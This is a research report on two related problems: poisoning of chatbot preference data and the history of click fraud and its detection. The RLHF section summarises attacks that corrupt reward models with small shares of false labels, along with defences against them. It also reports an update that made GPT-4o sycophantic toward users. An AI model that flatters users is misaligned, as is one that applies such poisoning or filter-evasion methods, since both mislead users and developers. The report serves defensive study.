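Feedback can change a commercial chatbot's behaviour even when no one is attacking it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

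The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. But OpenAI didn't isolate their effect, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

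Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in those ratings.

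By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release.

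As in the Llama 4 case on Arena, a filter for bots or false votes would not have prevented this, because the ratings may all have been sincere. The episode also shows that user ratings can change a widely used model enough for the public to notice, even when they are only one of several signals.

### Who can add false preferences?

Open feedback buttons let in the most people but give each of them the least control. Users choose the prompt and the rating, while the chatbot writes the answer. A user can open more accounts but can't know which ratings the developer will use or how much they will count.

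Contractors are easier to vet, but each one supplies much more of the data. The 143 people behind the large Anthropic dataset contributed an average of 0.7% of it each. One average contributor could have supplied the 0.5% that corrupted a reward model in Rando and Tramèr's test, and about seven together could have supplied the 5% needed to affect the chatbot. In that dataset, the same person wrote the prompt and chose between the answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that giving these jobs to different people would make an attack harder.

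According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI selected raters for its 2022 research partly by how well they agreed with others. Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement that year, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. This may have produced better prompts, but it would not have exposed a skilled attacker.

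Published datasets carry a different risk, because someone who adds records to a copy can write the answers as well as the labels. Even an unaltered copy may include fake votes. One dataset in *Best-of-Venom* takes its preferences from Reddit votes, so a developer who uses it gets any fake votes that Reddit failed to remove.

False votes meant for Arena's leaderboard would probably have a smaller direct effect on training. In one simulation described earlier, 696 false votes moved a model from second to first place. If that model had won half of its 20,071 earlier battles, the false votes would raise its win rate to only 51.7%. A reward model trained on those battles would learn a slight preference for the promoted model's style. Reinforcement learning might then amplify that preference, but none of these experiments tested this.

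### Asking several people

The simplest defence is to have several people judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. This works well when the better answer is obvious. Suppose 5% of raters are false and always choose the worse answer, while honest raters choose the better one 95% of the time. The false raters increase the share of wrong labels by 4.8 percentage points with one rater per pair, but by only 1.9 points with the majority of three.

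Majority voting doesn't reduce the effect of false raters on matters of taste. If honest raters agree on the better answer only 75% of the time, the same false raters add 3.8 percentage points to the share of wrong labels with one rater per comparison and 4.4 with three. The increase is larger with three because honest raters often split, which lets the false rater decide the label. The majority vote still reduces the total number of wrong labels.

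Arena can't apply this check to its existing votes, because visitors write their own prompts and each battle normally gets one vote. It would have to show the same answers to other people, who might not know what the first visitor wanted.

A developer can also give more weight to reliable raters. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first estimate which answer is better in each pair. They use these estimates to calculate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, then update them, giving reliable raters more influence. They repeat these steps until the results settle. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training.

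The method was designed for inconsistent raters, so it shouldn't be expected to stop a coordinated attack. Raters who always agree with each other may look reliable, especially if they judge most pairs honestly and lie only about one subject. The formula also gives a disputed pair at least half the weight of an unambiguous one.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting raters whose choices are inconsistent and questions whose answers change with the wording. This would help against people who click at random, but it could miss a disciplined attacker or a program, since either can be perfectly consistent.

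Some attacks work even when every label is correct. *DPOison-VL* (2026) altered images too slightly for people to notice and left the preferences about them valid, so asking more raters would only confirm the labels. The method applies to models that read images, but it shows that a developer has to check the prompts and answers as well as the votes.

### Filtering records and changing the training formula

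Developers can remove records whose labels a model predicts poorly, on the theory that false labels contradict the general pattern, but this has worked poorly. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of records with the largest training error, the share of longer answers fell only from 73% to 65%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

A few false labels are hard to find partly because many honest labels also differ from a reward model's predictions. In Rando and Tramèr's study, the predictions of a reward model trained without false labels differed from the recorded choice in about 27% of test pairs, although nobody had altered those pairs.

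Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three ways to detect false records, borrowed mainly from image recognition, on data in which 5% of the records were poisoned. They looked for unusual patterns in the model's internal representations, unusual effects on its training, and records with a large training error. None of these methods found most of the false records. Removing the 10% of records with the smallest error caught about 60% of the false records that had been carefully selected, but missed most of those chosen at random or by another method. An attacker who knew about this filter could choose records differently.

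Another approach limits the damage any false label can do, without trying to find the label. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) showed that, in a simplified form of DPO, reversing a label changes the training signal by a fixed amount that anyone with the data can calculate in advance. An attacker can use this to search for the fewest labels to reverse, and a defender can sometimes use it to prove that a given number of reversals cannot achieve a particular goal.

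*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same researchers, turns this into a defence. The developer first estimates the largest number of labels that might be false, then removes that many records, choosing those that would have the most effect if their labels were reversed. If up to 500 of 10,000 labels might be false, the developer removes 500 records and trains on the remaining 9,500. Any false labels still among them can shift the average training signal by at most 5.3% of the largest effect that one remaining record could have. Another version keeps every record but gives the influential ones less weight.

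This protection may remove honest, informative records even when there is no attack. The developer also has to guess the number of false labels. The guarantees apply only to the simplified model, and the tests on more complex ones were small and preliminary. Most earlier robust methods were designed for random mistakes, which are easier to average out than labels chosen by an attacker. *TPO* (2026) tested random label reversals and reversals chosen by the strength of the preference, at rates of 10% to 40%, but its models were also small.

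Using separate data sources for different stages of training looks more practical. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a clean reward model rarely chose the planted answers until they made up most of the chatbot's answers. They didn't continue training the chatbot with that reward model, so this was only a partial test. Sanderson and colleagues provide some support, because their attack on reinforcement learning needed false data in two stages. If those stages used unrelated sources, an attacker would have to reach both.

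For tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, developers can use a program to check whether an answer is correct instead of using preference data. This removes false preferences from that part of the training. Developers still need preference data where the question is which of two acceptable answers people like better.

### What remains untested at a leading laboratory

The largest chatbot trained in these attack experiments had 13 billion parameters, and most had 7 or 8 billion. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between 7B and 13B models, but that range is too narrow to predict how a much larger model would respond. Hillel and colleagues tested the first step of their attack on GPT-5, which gave the false statement in 43% of trials when asked to choose at random. They couldn't test whether upvoting those answers would have changed the model.

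It is also unclear whether more data would protect a large laboratory. Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of false records. If so, a few hundred could matter even among millions. Rando and Tramèr's results suggested that the share of false records mattered more. Both could be right, because extra honest data helps only if it covers the subject under attack. Hillel and colleagues added at most 10,000 honest records, far too few to settle the question for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

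Commercial developers may also use private filters, combine many reward signals and retrain their models repeatedly. Each of these could weaken the effect of a false preference, but the GPT-4o update shows that combining signals can go wrong. A laboratory could measure its exposure by adding known false records to a copy of its data, training a separate model on that copy and checking whether its usual tests detect the difference.

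## How have click fraud and its detection changed each other?

Google began charging advertisers by the click in February 2002, and it has been filtering out fake clicks ever since. Each time Google and other advertising companies have blocked one way of faking clicks, fraudsters have found another, and this history shows which defences lasted.

### Why anyone fakes a click

A publisher (the owner of a website that carries ads) earns a share of what an advertiser pays for each click. Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, put the usual share for search ads at 70%. At that rate, a fake click that costs the advertiser a dollar earns the publisher 70 cents.

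Advertisers, by contrast, use click fraud to exhaust a rival's budget. Suppose an accounting firm pays $10 a click to appear when people search for "tax return", and limits its spending to $100 a day. A competitor can use up the $100 with ten clicks. The firm's ad then disappears until the next day, while the competitor's ad moves up the page and may cost less because fewer companies are bidding.

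After advertisers sued Google, Tuzhilin, a New York University professor, reviewed the company's defences in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* (2006). Tuzhilin considered dishonest publishers a more serious problem for Google than dishonest advertisers. Most of the dishonest publishers' invalid clicks were on the sites of small publishers such as bloggers, who could sign up online and had little reputation to lose.

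### Google's first filters

Google started with three filters, which removed only the most basic invalid clicks, and added no others until the summer of 2003. By 2006 it was checking clicks in several stages. Online filters applied mostly simple rules to every click soon after it happened. Automated alerts then examined more signals over longer periods and passed suspicious patterns to a team of about two dozen investigators, who also handled complaints. The alerts could be more sensitive than the filters because they didn't remove clicks. One alert detected an attack the filters had missed, a loosely coordinated one on an advertiser from many internet addresses.

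Google did not have to catch every fake click immediately because it could refund advertisers later. When it closed a publisher's account, it refunded advertisers for all of that publisher's clicks over a certain period, including the genuine ones.

Google could not define an invalid click in a way that software could apply in every case, because validity depended on why the person had clicked. Someone who clicks on an ad twice may be comparing products or trying to waste the advertiser's money. Even identifying accidental double clicks requires an arbitrary time limit, because a second click after a quarter of a second can't reflect a new decision and one after ten seconds can, but no particular moment in between separates the two. Google charged for the second click of a double click until March 2005 and lost noticeable revenue when it stopped. Tuzhilin thought it should have stopped much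 sooner.

In practice, Google treated a click as invalid if it broke one of the company's rules or differed enough from normal behaviour. It kept the details secret because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. For example, if a filter flagged anyone who clicked on the same ad 100 times in a week, a fraudster who knew the limit could stop at 99. For the same reason, Google gave advertisers only totals, usually daily ones, so they couldn't find out whether they had paid for a particular click. They had to trust a company that earned money from every fake click it missed. Tuzhilin found that engineers set the thresholds without involving the finance department, and that management had discussed the financial effects of only one rule, the one on double-clicks.

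Users must place similar trust in a leaderboard that keeps its filters secret, and Tuzhilin's review shows how hard it is to check from the inside whether that trust is justified. Other filters had already caught all but 2% to 3% of the clicks flagged by one new filter at Google. That could mean few invalid clicks were left, or that all the filters detected the same kinds. Google had no sample of clicks known to be genuine or fake, so it couldn't calculate its detection rate. Tuzhilin judged the company's efforts reasonable but found the evidence too indirect to prove that the filters removed most invalid clicks.

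### Slower clicks from more computers

Fraudsters could avoid rules against rapid clicking by spreading their clicks over many computers. In *Click Fraud 2007*, Granville (2007) wrote that simple signs, such as sudden bursts of clicks or anonymous connections from distant countries, had once exposed most bad clicks but no longer did.

Clickbot.A was an early example of the slower approach. It was a botnet, a network of infected computers that someone controls without their owners' knowledge. Daswani and Stoppelman report in *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A* that it grew from about 100 computers in mid-May 2006 to more than 100,000 a month later. The operator limited each internet address to 20 clicks in total. For at least part of the time, each computer attempted only one click every 15 minutes. The operator spread the clicks across many small search engines that showed other companies' ads, so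 that none of them would see much unusual traffic.

This caution limited the profit. Daswani and Stoppelman, who worked at Google, estimated the most the botnet could have cost the company's advertisers. If 100,000 computers clicked 20 times each, they would produce two million clicks. The researchers assumed that one in ten led to a page with Google ads, that half of those led to a click on an ad, and that each ad click cost 50 cents. The total was $50,000, or 50 cents per infected computer, and the operator would have received only part of it. To earn more without clicking faster, the operator would have needed more computers or more advertising networks.

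Google marked every click that matched Clickbot.A's pattern as invalid. The investigators were lucky that the operator had left a backup of the botnet's code on a public server and had not put a password on its control page, which made the botnet easier to study.

Daswani and Stoppelman saw a reason not to shut such a botnet down immediately. The operator could move to a spare control server, and the investigators would have to start again. If the investigators could already recognise the clicks and refund them, they might learn more by watching the botnet.

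*What's Clicking What?* (Miller, Pearce and colleagues, 2011) found that click fraud had become specialised work, with different people handling different parts. The researchers examined two botnets, Fiesta and 7cy, which they obtained from services that install software on other people's computers for a fee. They also studied how the bots imitated the timing and location of human clicks.

### Paying less for visitors who don't buy

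Advertising networks also made fake clicks less profitable without identifying them. Under a system called smart pricing, a network charges advertisers less for clicks from a publisher whose visitors rarely buy anything. Pearce and colleagues give the example of two publishers that each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, of whom ten per publisher buy something. One publisher adds 100 fake clicks, which halves its purchase rate from 10% to 5%, so the network halves the price per click. That publisher now has twice as many clicks at half the price, so it earns no more than before.

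The operators of ZeroAccess, a botnet of about 1.9 million computers in August 2013, got around this by sending advertisers real people. One of their programs clicked on ads in a hidden browser window, but another waited for the computer's owner to search for something and click on a result, then sent the owner to a related advertiser instead. Since the owner was already looking for something similar, some of these visits could end in a purchase. Pearce and colleagues found that traffic sellers with more hijacked searches tended to have somewhat higher purchase rates, although the rates varied widely. They estimated that ZeroAccess produced about a million fraudulent clicks a day, costing advertisers around $100,000, but warned that this was a rough figure.

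On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol, the European Union's police agency, seized the servers that directed these clicks. This let the researchers run a rare test. Sellers who relied on the botnet should have lost much of their traffic at once. Many did, but some honest sellers also had sudden drops, such as when an advertiser's budget ran out. Even when the researchers compared two ordinary days, their statistical test flagged many sellers. They combined several signals to list about 2,000 suspects, inspected each one by hand, and were confident about only 54. As with the surge of votes on the Arabic speech leaderboard, a sudden change was a reason to investigate but not proof of fraud.

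The botnet's operators resumed some of the clicking within hours, because the infected computers could still pass new instructions to one another. A day later they stopped all of it and sent out a module containing the words "WHITE FLAG". They returned in March 2014 without the search hijacking, which had been the hardest part to detect. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again* describes another return after six months of inactivity, with a much smaller botnet. The seizure may have helped to reduce the fraud.

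### Fake visitors on fake websites

Advertisers now buy much of their ad space through automated auctions held in the fraction of a second before a page loads. An offer of space can pass through several companies before it reaches a buyer, who may never see the page. This has allowed fraudsters to fake websites as well as visitors.

*Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, a 2018 press release from federal prosecutors in Brooklyn, describes the ad fraud operation known as Methbot. It alleges that between September 2014 and December 2016, the group rented more than 1,900 servers in commercial data centres and used them to load ads on imitations of more than 5,000 websites. The software simulated mouse movements, stopped videos partway through and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. Businesses paid more than $7 million for ads that nobody saw.

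Ordinary people rarely browse from a data centre, so visits from its internet addresses are an easy warning sign of fraud. Methbot's operators allegedly leased more than 650,000 addresses, about 340 per server, and falsely registered them as home connections, so they looked residential to anyone who checked the registration.

A second operation, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), used real home internet connections. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and the bot-detection company White Ops, describes it as three linked operations. At their peak, they had up to 700,000 infected computers active at a time. The operations controlled more than a million IP addresses, imitated over 10,000 websites and sold ad space through more than 60,000 accounts. They generated at least 3 billion offers of ad space a day, although advertisers did not buy all of them.

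3ve's operators also checked whether security companies had flagged their infected computers, and their software would not run on a machine where it found certain security tools. At first, this prevented researchers from running their samples. Prosecutors said one part of 3ve cost advertisers more than $29 million between December 2015 and October 2018. That part used 1.7 million infected computers, so advertisers lost about $17 per computer.

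Google and White Ops decided that blocking 3ve's known addresses would only interrupt it, because the operators could get new ones quickly. Instead, they studied the network without alerting the operators and secretly assembled a group of companies to help shut it down. In October and November 2018, police arrested three men in Malaysia, Bulgaria and Estonia. The FBI took control of 31 internet domains and obtained warrants to search 89 servers. Prosecutors charged eight men over the two schemes, and five of them were still at large. Google and White Ops reported that the botnets could no longer produce fraudulent ad traffic.

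### Checking who may sell a website's space

In 2017, the IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, introduced ads.txt, a standard that made it harder to sell space on an imitation website. A publisher posts a public file on its own site listing the companies that may sell its ad space, and a buyer who checks the file can refuse offers from unlisted companies. Getting onto the list requires the publisher's permission or access to its server, so a seller can't pass the check just by putting the publisher's name in an offer.

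The list can't show whether a site's visitors are real, even when the site and the seller of its ad space are genuine. Google and White Ops found signs that 3ve's operators also sold visits from bots, a type of fraud in which a publisher may pay for extra traffic without knowing it is fake. A dishonest company can also get onto a list by persuading a publisher to authorise it, and the list has no effect if buyers don't check it. The first version covered websites but not mobile apps, which part of 3ve also counterfeited. A version for apps followed in 2019.

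The new lists didn't stop 3ve from growing to billions of daily offers in 2017. But they were voluntary and few publishers had them at first, so 3ve's growth is a poor test of how well the lists work when most publishers and buyers use them.

### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The advertising industry's standards now classify fake traffic by how hard it is to detect. The Media Rating Council, a US body that sets audience measurement standards and accredits companies that meet them, defines two categories in its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020).

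General invalid traffic is what a company can find with lists and routine checks. It includes visits from known bots, from data centres that consistently produce invalid traffic, and from devices that can't display an image. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic requires deeper analysis, comparison of several sources of evidence, or human investigation. This kind includes clicks from infected computers, people paid to click, and websites disguised as other websites. Accredited companies must filter out general invalid traffic, but the council only strongly encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind.

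The council can reclassify traffic as general if the industry agrees on a list or a simple test for detecting what used to require an investigation. Fraudsters can also move their traffic in the other direction, by making it harder to detect. Methbot's servers would have been easy to filter if their addresses had appeared on a list of data centres, but the false registrations meant that investigators had to look at other evidence.

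Infected computers are particularly hard to deal with because their owners still use them. Blocking the whole computer would stop the fraud but also exclude a real customer. The standard requires companies to remove the fake activity and try to keep the owner's genuine visits.

The council uses "invalid" instead of "fraudulent" because a company often can't tell what someone intended. A program that archives web pages may load ads without trying to earn money. Those views still shouldn't count, since no potential customer saw the ads. Using the term "invalid" solves part of the problem Tuzhilin described, because a company can exclude known software without proving a motive, but it doesn't help much with a person who clicks for a dishonest reason.

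### Blocking before the sale or removing views afterwards

A company can act on suspected fake traffic before or after an ad appears. Before the sale, a buyer can compare the visitor's address or device with a list of suspected bots and decline to bid. After the ad has appeared, a measurement company can leave the view out of the advertiser's totals.

Blocking bots before an ad is sold saves the advertiser money and keeps the fraudulent site from earning any. But it also shows the fraudster that the bot was detected, so they can change one detail at a time and keep the versions that still receive ads. In *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), the Media Rating Council warns that this makes early blocking less effective over time. Blocking can also hide a site's bot traffic from advertisers, because reports on the site may leave out blocked visits.

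Removing invalid traffic later gives the fraudster less information and the company more time to examine the evidence. The council requires this later removal for general invalid traffic even when a company also checks for bots before the sale. A third option is to mark a visit as invalid beforehand but show the ad anyway, so that the fraudster notices nothing. However, the council doesn't set rules for billing, so its standard doesn't guarantee advertisers a refund for views that a company removes from the count.

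Detection also has no effect if nobody acts on it. The council wrote its 2025 statement after Adalytics, an advertising research firm, reported that companies had shown ads to bots, including one that identified itself as a bot. The council replied that detection firms provide lists or advice, and the companies that buy and sell ad space decide whether to use them. Its audits check the detection firms' work but not those decisions. The council had not tested each of Adalytics's examples, and it had its own reputation to defend because it had accredited some of the firms that Adalytics criticised. Even if its explanation is right, an advertiser could pay for accurate bot detection and still pay for ads shown to bots.

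A leaderboard has an advantage here because the same company collects the votes, filters them and publishes the scores. If the company discards suspicious votes without telling the voter, an attacker has to watch the public ranking to see whether fake votes counted, and other people's votes could easily hide the effect of a small test.

### AI agents that browse for someone else

In 2025, companies began selling AI agents that could use a web browser on a customer's behalf. This weakened the assumption that clicks by software never lead to purchases. If an agent clicks on an ad for running shoes and buys a pair for its owner, the advertiser gains a customer even though no person saw the ad. A fraudster's agent could visit the same page, read the description and leave without buying, as most real shoppers do.

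The council's 2020 standard predates these products. It lists automated browsing as an example of sophisticated invalid traffic, but exempts some legitimate browsing from data centres. Advertisers will have to decide whether to pay for visits from honest agents. If they do, filters that look only for signs of automation will remove some visits they want. Purchases would be better evidence, but they often happen too long after the click to help a filter that must decide quickly.

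Agents cost more to run than scripts, so fraudsters have reason to use them only where a script no longer works or each click is worth a lot. Deciding what to do about honest agents is easier for a leaderboard meant to measure human preferences, because it can exclude votes from any agent it recognises, even if the agent's owner is honest.

### Which defences had a lasting effect

Filters against crude clicking permanently raised fraudsters' costs, at least on the large networks. Pearce and colleagues wrote in 2014 that advertising networks could easily detect both hired clickers and simple stand-alone scripts. To cheat a large network, fraudsters then needed many computers or addresses that looked genuine. But these cost botnet operators less than it sounds, because they used other people's computers and electricity.

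Smart pricing and ads.txt also made fraud harder. Smart pricing rewarded purchases and ads.txt required a publisher's permission, neither of which a fraudster could produce just by sending more traffic. Fraudsters could still hijack real shoppers or send bots to a genuine website, but both took more work than generating clicks or typing in a false name.

Blocking particular addresses or servers mostly moved the fraud elsewhere. The Hacker News (2018) reported that one branch of 3ve used data centres even though they looked suspicious, partly because its operators could find new ones as soon as companies blocked the old ones. Google intended some of this displacement. Tuzhilin wrote that if Google made fraud difficult and unrewarding enough, sensible fraudsters would look for easier targets. That would protect Google's advertisers, but a smaller network might receive more fake clicks. Smaller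 leaderboards could have the same problem if Arena improves its defences and they don't.

Arrests created a risk for fraudsters that filters could not. AdExchanger's *Why The DOJ Finally Cracked Down On Ad Fraud* reports that before the 2018 charges, people behind an exposed scheme usually disappeared and soon started again. But catching three men took years of investigation and cooperation between several countries, and prosecutors had a clear financial crime to pursue because advertisers had lost money. Leaderboard operators would probably find it harder to get help from law enforcement, because a false vote doesn't directly take money from anyone unless somebody has bet on the result.

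## How much fake traffic do advertising's filters catch?

An advertising network knows how many clicks its filters rejected but not how many fake clicks they missed, just as Reddit doesn't know how many fake votes it missed. A published figure for detected fraud therefore can't be used on its own to calculate the share of fake clicks that the filters catch.

The ad network and the advertiser each have part of the missing information and a reason not to share it. Dave, Guha and Zhang (2012), in *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*, point out that a network can follow a person across many companies' ads but usually can't see what happens after a click. An advertiser sees only what visitors do on its own site. If the two pooled their records, the advertiser could invent fraud to get a discount, and the network could face legal trouble over users' privacy.

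Researchers have worked around this by estimating the share of fake clicks from how visitors behave, and by sending fake visitors of their own and counting how many got past the filters.

### Advertising nonsense

Dave and colleagues used the first approach. They signed up as three advertisers, with pages about a celebrity, yoga and lawnmowers, and bought 216 ads on ten networks, including Google, Bing and Facebook. Alongside the ordinary ads, they ran control ads that had the same targeting but only five random dictionary words as text. Few people would click on these control ads deliberately, so nearly all the clicks they got should be fake or accidental.

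Some ads led straight to the advertiser's page, while others led first to an obstacle, such as a five-second wait or another link to click. People who wanted to see the page should be more likely to get past the obstacle than bots or people who had clicked by mistake. The researchers then counted engaged visitors, usually defined as those who stayed at least five seconds and moved the mouse.

Suppose the ordinary ad and the control ad appear equally often, and 200 visitors from the ordinary ad and 50 from the control ad get past the obstacle. The researchers would subtract the 50 and treat the other 150 as genuine. If 15 of the 200 visitors from the ordinary ad are engaged, about a tenth of genuine visitors engage. If another 1,000 clicks go straight to the page and produce 60 engaged visitors, then at that rate about 600 of the clicks are genuine and the other 40% are unwanted. This assumes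 that the obstacle doesn't change how genuine visitors behave once they are past it.

On Google's and Bing's search ads, the estimates for yoga and lawnmowers roughly matched the share of clicks that the networks had charged for. The celebrity estimate didn't, and the researchers traced the difference to more than 50 clicks from software that hijacks people's searches. The networks had charged for at least 48 of them. The two matches are weak evidence that the networks' filters worked, because the researchers had assumed they did when checking their own method. The researchers also published most of their estimates only relative to one another, to avoid embarrassing the networks.

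The control ads gave more direct evidence. They attracted about 30,000 clicks. The researchers investigated 26% of the clicks on the reputable networks and judged all of the investigated clicks invalid. The networks had typically discounted only 6% to 20% of the clicks. Even if every discounted click was among those investigated, the networks caught 23% to 77% of that group. If nearly all the clicks on the control ads were unwanted, as the researchers intended, the networks caught only about 6% to 20% of the unwanted clicks.

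These figures cover more than bots. Some of the clicks came from a botnet that clicked once a day from each internet address, and only when the computer's owner clicked on a search result. Others occurred when people mistyped a web address and landed on a page that clicked an ad for them, or when they tried to squash a cartoon ant in a phone game and hit the ad instead. The advertiser gains nothing from the game player's accidental click, but a bot detector would correctly classify the player as human.

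Mobile networks varied widely in the share of clicks they charged for. One charged for more than a third, although over 95% of its visitors left within a second. On another, the random words attracted clicks at almost the same rate as the real ad, and the network charged for most of them. A third charged for less than 1% of clicks. None supplied the about 25 engaged visitors the method needs for a stable estimate.

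### Sending bots to watch videos

A test with known bots gives a true detection rate, at least for those bots. In *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2015) uploaded videos and sent their own bots to watch them. They used random characters as titles so that hardly anyone else would find the videos, and a check of 209 of them found only 21 views by outsiders in three months.

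The first bots tested were crude and watched one video 100 to 500 times a day from a single internet address. YouTube's public counter left out every view. Dailymotion's counted nearly all of them at 100 views a day and 85% at 500. Vimeo and two smaller sites, Myvideo.de and TV UOL, caught less than 5% of the fake views.

The researchers then tested the counters that determine payments, using 20 views a day in which the bot watched an entire ad. YouTube left 93% of the fake views out of its public counter but only 18% out of the paid one. For Dailymotion, the figures were 3% and 28%. YouTube could evidently recognise most of these views as fake, yet it counted most of them for payment. Its support staff had attributed such differences to people who watched the ad but not the video, although these bots watched both. More than 11 months later, the paid figures hadn't changed.

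Marciel and colleagues also bought ads on their own videos to see whether the advertiser would have to pay for fake views. Their bots watched 301 of these ads on four videos. For two of the videos, YouTube suspended the uploader's account within days and refunded the charges. For the other two, it charged €5.65 for 91 ads and had refunded nothing after eight months, although its public counter included only 25 of the views. If a repeat of one test also ended in a refund, YouTube eventually cancelled the charges for about 70% of the fake ad views. That is much better than 18%, although some of these bots were more aggressive.

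YouTube's public counter also left out some views by real people. It omitted 2.4% of views by volunteers recruited through social media and 10.3% of views by people paid to watch. Dailymotion's omitted 11% to 12% of real views, a larger share than it omitted for the bots that made 20 views a day. Technical faults may explain some of the missing views.

These tests are more than ten years old, so they provide little evidence about either company's current filters, but they show how much a detection rate depends on the test. When the researchers spread the views over 10 to 40 computers, YouTube's public counter accepted more than 73% of them. The counter also took 12 days to start discounting views from a previously unseen address, so a one-week test of such addresses would have suggested that it had no filter.

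### Buying "undetectable" visitors

Bots built by researchers may be easier or harder to catch than the ones publishers buy, so for *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits from 20 sellers on a marketplace where sellers advertise their traffic as real. They gave each seller a web address containing a different random string. Nobody else knew these addresses, so every recorded visit was fake and the researchers knew which seller had sent it.

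They received 507,080 requests between September and November 2023. DataDome, a commercial bot-detection service, detected 55% of them, and its rival BotD detected 47%. The companies advertised accuracy of 99% and 99.5%.

Those claims could still be true. If 10 of every 1,000 visitors to a website are bots and a filter catches five of them without flagging any people, it classifies 995 visitors correctly, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Its detection rate is only 50%. When most visitors are real, a filter can be highly accurate and still miss most bots.

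Both services did well against some sellers and badly against others. DataDome caught 97% of one seller's requests and 3% of another's. BotD caught nearly everything from one seller and nothing from three others. DataDome caught 79% to 90% of the requests from those three, so a website using both services would have caught many bots that BotD missed.

About 83% of the requests came from networks publicly listed as suspicious. Blocking all of those networks would have caught more of these bots than either DataDome or BotD did. Venugopalan and colleagues suspect that the services avoid doing this because real people use the same networks. Their own method looks for inconsistencies in what a browser reports about itself. Adding it would have raised the detection rates to about 77% for DataDome and 71% for BotD, but it also flagged about 3% of real users.

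Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (2025) describes a similar test that Shailin Dhar, an advertising consultant, ran in 2016. Dhar bought a website, filled it with copied articles and paid for visits from a botnet. Integral Ad Science, a company that checks online ads for fraud, identified 17% of the visits as fake. The seller thought that was unusually high and said the normal figure was about 5%.

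### What Adalytics found

Adalytics used data from three crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically. Their operators were not trying to commit fraud. HTTP Archive, which records how websites are built, identifies itself as a bot, and its identifier has been on the advertising industry's list of known bots since 2013. URLScan, which opens web pages to check whether they are dangerous, often presents itself as an ordinary browser. Adalytics did not name the third crawler.

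Some publishers' pages use an Integral Ad Science tool to check whether a visitor is a bot, and the crawlers' records include its results. In a sample covering more than 1,200 websites from 2019 to 2024, the tool labelled URLScan as valid traffic 77% of the time. For HTTP Archive, Adalytics gives the figure as 17% in its summary and 16% in the main text. The tool therefore detected URLScan, which usually hid its identity, about 23% of the time, and HTTP Archive, which didn't, 83% or 84% of the time. The failures to detect HTTP Archive are more surprising, because the tool could have recognised that crawler from a list.

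Adalytics does not report how many visits each percentage is based on, or how it counted visits with contradictory classifications. During one visit to a Swiss news page, the tool classified URLScan as a bot 40 times and as valid 17 times. Results for a single site could also differ greatly from the average. On the *Washington Post*'s website, for example, the tool labelled HTTP Archive as valid in 22 of 32 months.

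Adalytics also found ads from thousands of brands on pages that the crawlers had opened. It wrote that log files and invoices suggested some advertisers had paid for ads shown to declared bots. But it warned that an ad can appear even when a filter has recognised the bot, and it did not estimate the total cost.

### The companies' replies

The Media Rating Council replied that Adalytics had focused on blocking bots before the sale and overlooked the later removal of known bots from the count. The council thought most of what Adalytics saw might be visits that companies had marked as invalid in advance but shown ads to anyway. Its annual audits check that accredited companies apply the industry's list of bots, which includes HTTP Archive.

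However, the council had not audited the Integral Ad Science tool. It also doesn't examine billing, so it couldn't confirm that advertisers had avoided paying for the ads. It acknowledged that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected.

DoubleVerify (2025), another company that checks ads for fraud, reviewed all 115 of the Adalytics report's examples of ads shown to bots. It found no sign that its system had measured 62 of them, and another 10 were too old for its records. It matched the remaining 43 to its records and reported that it had marked every one as invalid after the ad appeared.

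DoubleVerify also objected to calling the study an analysis of declared bots. More than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, whose chief executive told DoubleVerify that the tool would defeat its purpose by identifying itself. Adalytics had written that URLScan doesn't always identify itself, but this was easy to miss, and DoubleVerify pointed to news coverage that got it wrong. DoubleVerify added that the 27 examples from 2024 came from test campaigns or other settings in which its early filtering was turned off. Adalytics had treated a phrase in some ads' code as a sign that the advertiser was paying for bot avoidance. According to DoubleVerify, a separate buying platform had written that code, and in at least one case the advertiser hadn't turned the service on.

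DoubleVerify's finding that it caught all 43 ads reasonably answers the charge that it missed these particular bots. It doesn't show how many fraudulent bots the company misses, because Adalytics chose the ads as illustrations, nearly all of them involved the same crawler, and DoubleVerify checked them against its own records. If the ads had been a random sample, catching all 43 would have been good evidence of a detection rate above 90%. The finding also doesn't apply to the figures for Integral Ad Science.

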